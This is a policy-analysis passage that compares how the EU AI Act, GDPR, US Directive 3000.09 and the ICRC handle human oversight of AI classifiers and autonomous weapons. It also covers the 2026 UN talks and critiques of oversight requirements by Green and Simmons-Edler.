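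Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The software that clears normal mammograms without a radiologist therefore reached the European market before Article 14 applied to it.

The Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. European armed forces can therefore use a classifier to choose targets without meeting Article 14, although the law of armed conflict still applies.

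### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this phrase does not require a human in the loop, and that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A commander can meet the standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A Pentagon official claimed that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the 2023 text does not require this.

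The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. These must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It calls on developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", with a note that this does not mean eliminating risk by never firing. The military benefit of firing therefore counts when officials decide how many errors to accept.

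In the United States, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before entering service. Among other things, these officials check that the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

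Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review but not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

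Mines and cyber weapons fall outside the directive altogether.

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense where there is little time to act and few civilians are nearby. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is supposed to hit, so a supervised battery like Patriot, defending a base against missiles, would qualify even though Patriot killed three airmen in 2003.

On 5 June 2026 the President ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable AI. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary in a letter that weakening the reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego added that an adversary might cause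 such an incident to get an ally to restrict American access to its bases.

Congress was also considering a defence bill, approved by a Senate committee on 10 June, that emphasises human judgment but largely endorses autonomous weapons, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The Red Cross position of 2021

The ICRC (2021) proposed that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It would allow others only within limits on their targets, surroundings and supervision, much like the three kinds of control applied to missile defence.

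The argument in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) starts from the premise that someone who activates an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The user's uncertainty depends on the weapon. The crew of a ship's missile defence system can foresee its targets much better than someone who sends a drone to search a town for fighters.

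The scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on the meaning of "explain". If users must be able to explain why a classifier chose a target, the ban could cover most weapons with large neural networks, because even the developers of these networks can't understand the rules they learn. If good test results are enough, the ban could cover very few.

The ban on targeting people is clearer, and no improvement in accuracy would lift it. A critic might object that a weapon that targets tanks also kills the people inside them. The ICRC can reply that such a weapon only has to recognise a military object, not judge whether a particular person is a lawful target. That reply addresses the problem of distinction, but it is less convincing as an answer to the moral objection, because the crew still die by a machine's decision.

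### What triggers human involvement

| Instrument | Trigger | Human involvement | Role of the three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Review on request if the organisation relies on a contract or consent | Reversibility helps determine what is significant; review is a control measure |
| AI Act Article 14 | A high-risk use | People able to supervise and stop the system; two to confirm a biometric match | All three guide additions to the list |
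| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | Judgment over the use of force; senior review of some weapons | Mostly control measures; utility affects how much failure is acceptable |
| ICRC position | An autonomous weapon | Supervision and limits on use; a ban if the weapon is unpredictable or targets people | Mostly control measures |

None of the four requires anyone to compare the classifier's errors with those of a person doing the same job, although the case for driverless cars rests on that comparison. One possible reason is that a regulator can see in advance whether software screens job applicants, but measuring how often the software and a recruiter would each be wrong takes time and agreement on the right answers. Without the comparison, an organisation may have to supervise a good classifier closely while nobody examines a worse human process.

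### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing rules. Their mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

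More than 100 states had wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The ICRC had argued that the experts' draft was already a good enough basis for negotiations, and had warned in a joint statement with the UN Secretary-General that the risks had "intensified", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports.

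According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations on autonomous weapons, so the talks will continue until 2028. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had reported that the United States was also seeking to block binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both countries. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes the result as a minimal consensus.

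The convention works by consensus, so one state can again block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and neither the United States nor Russia joined the mine ban.

### One classifier at a stadium and a military base

Suppose a football stadium in the EU keeps out banned fans with a camera program that compares the faces of people approaching the gate with a watchlist. If the program wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000, it would wrongly match about five in a crowd of 50,000, and without human checks those fans would miss the game. Once Article 14 applies, and assuming privacy law allows the scanning at all, two people must confirm each match before the stadium turns anyone away. If each person takes two minutes per match, checking the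 five false matches takes 20 minutes of work in total.

Suppose a military base connects the same program to a gun. The AI Act would not apply, even if the base is in the EU. At an American base, Directive 3000.09 would require a senior review, because the exemption for defensive weapons covers only those that fire at objects. If the gun passed, it could fire without anyone confirming the match. If 200 innocent people approached the gate each day, the program would wrongly select one as a target about every 50 days.

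The gun is more plausibly autonomous than semi-autonomous, because the program determines which passer-by is a person on the watchlist. The base might still argue that the gun needs no senior review, since an officer put every name on the list and a weapon that attacks only individuals whom an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous. The ICRC's proposal would ban the gun either way, because it targets people.

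European law would thus require two people to check a decision that could make a fan miss a game, while American policy could allow a fatal shot that nobody had checked. If the rules depended on whether a mistake could be reversed, the stricter one would apply to the gun. The difference probably reflects who wrote the rules more than any judgment about the classifier, since the EU has little power over its members' armed forces and the Pentagon wrote the directive for its own forces.

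The directive and the ICRC's proposal differ much less when the target is an object. If the base used a different classifier to shoot down incoming drones while an operator watched, the directive would exempt the weapon from senior review, and the ICRC's proposal could allow it within limits.

### Oversight that legitimises a weak system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. In Green's view, the policies then do harm by making faulty programs look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame for failures to the person supervising the program.

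After the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB criticised both Uber's safety management and the distracted operator, but prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

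Defenders of oversight rules can reply that these rules are rarely the only safeguard. The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A person with real authority can also hear facts that the program never received, such as why a father photographed his son. Green's proposal has drawbacks too, because officials who decide without software would not have to prove that they decide well, and a long approval process could keep a worse human system in place.

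Despite these replies, an agency should still test its overseers. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it does not expressly require an experiment to show that they do. An agency could run one cheaply by giving reviewers planted cases, as airports do with their X-ray screeners. If the reviewers approved most of the wrong decisions among those cases, the agency would have to judge the classifier as though it were acting without supervision.

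### Categories that miss changes in use

A second criticism is that a system's legal label may no longer fit once the system is in use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a loitering weapon may switch between attacking with and without a person's authorisation. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, though its label stays the same. Software that only advises commanders can still influence who is killed.

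Simmons-Edler and colleagues would base oversight on behaviour instead. They would apply stricter rules to any system that depends on machine learning, carries risks such as misidentifying targets, and contributes with some autonomy to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. They count Lavender among the systems of concern. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if the operator simply accepts a program's suggestions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also argues for updating the definition, so that the software linking detection to attack counts as a weapon system in its own right.

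The directive is less rigid than this criticism suggests, because an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Commanders also may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. If the review rule had existed when engineers took an automatic mode used at the edge of space and adapted it to Patriot's crowded airspace, it could have prompted another review.

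But someone has to decide what "substantially" means. Ten software updates could each be too small to trigger a review and together produce a very different weapon. A test based on behaviour would cover almost any weapon that uses learned image recognition to help choose targets, which might leave reviewers little time for the most dangerous ones. The Pentagon could keep its categories but make them harder to apply too broadly by having each approval list the terrain, weather and software version tested, and be valid only for those.
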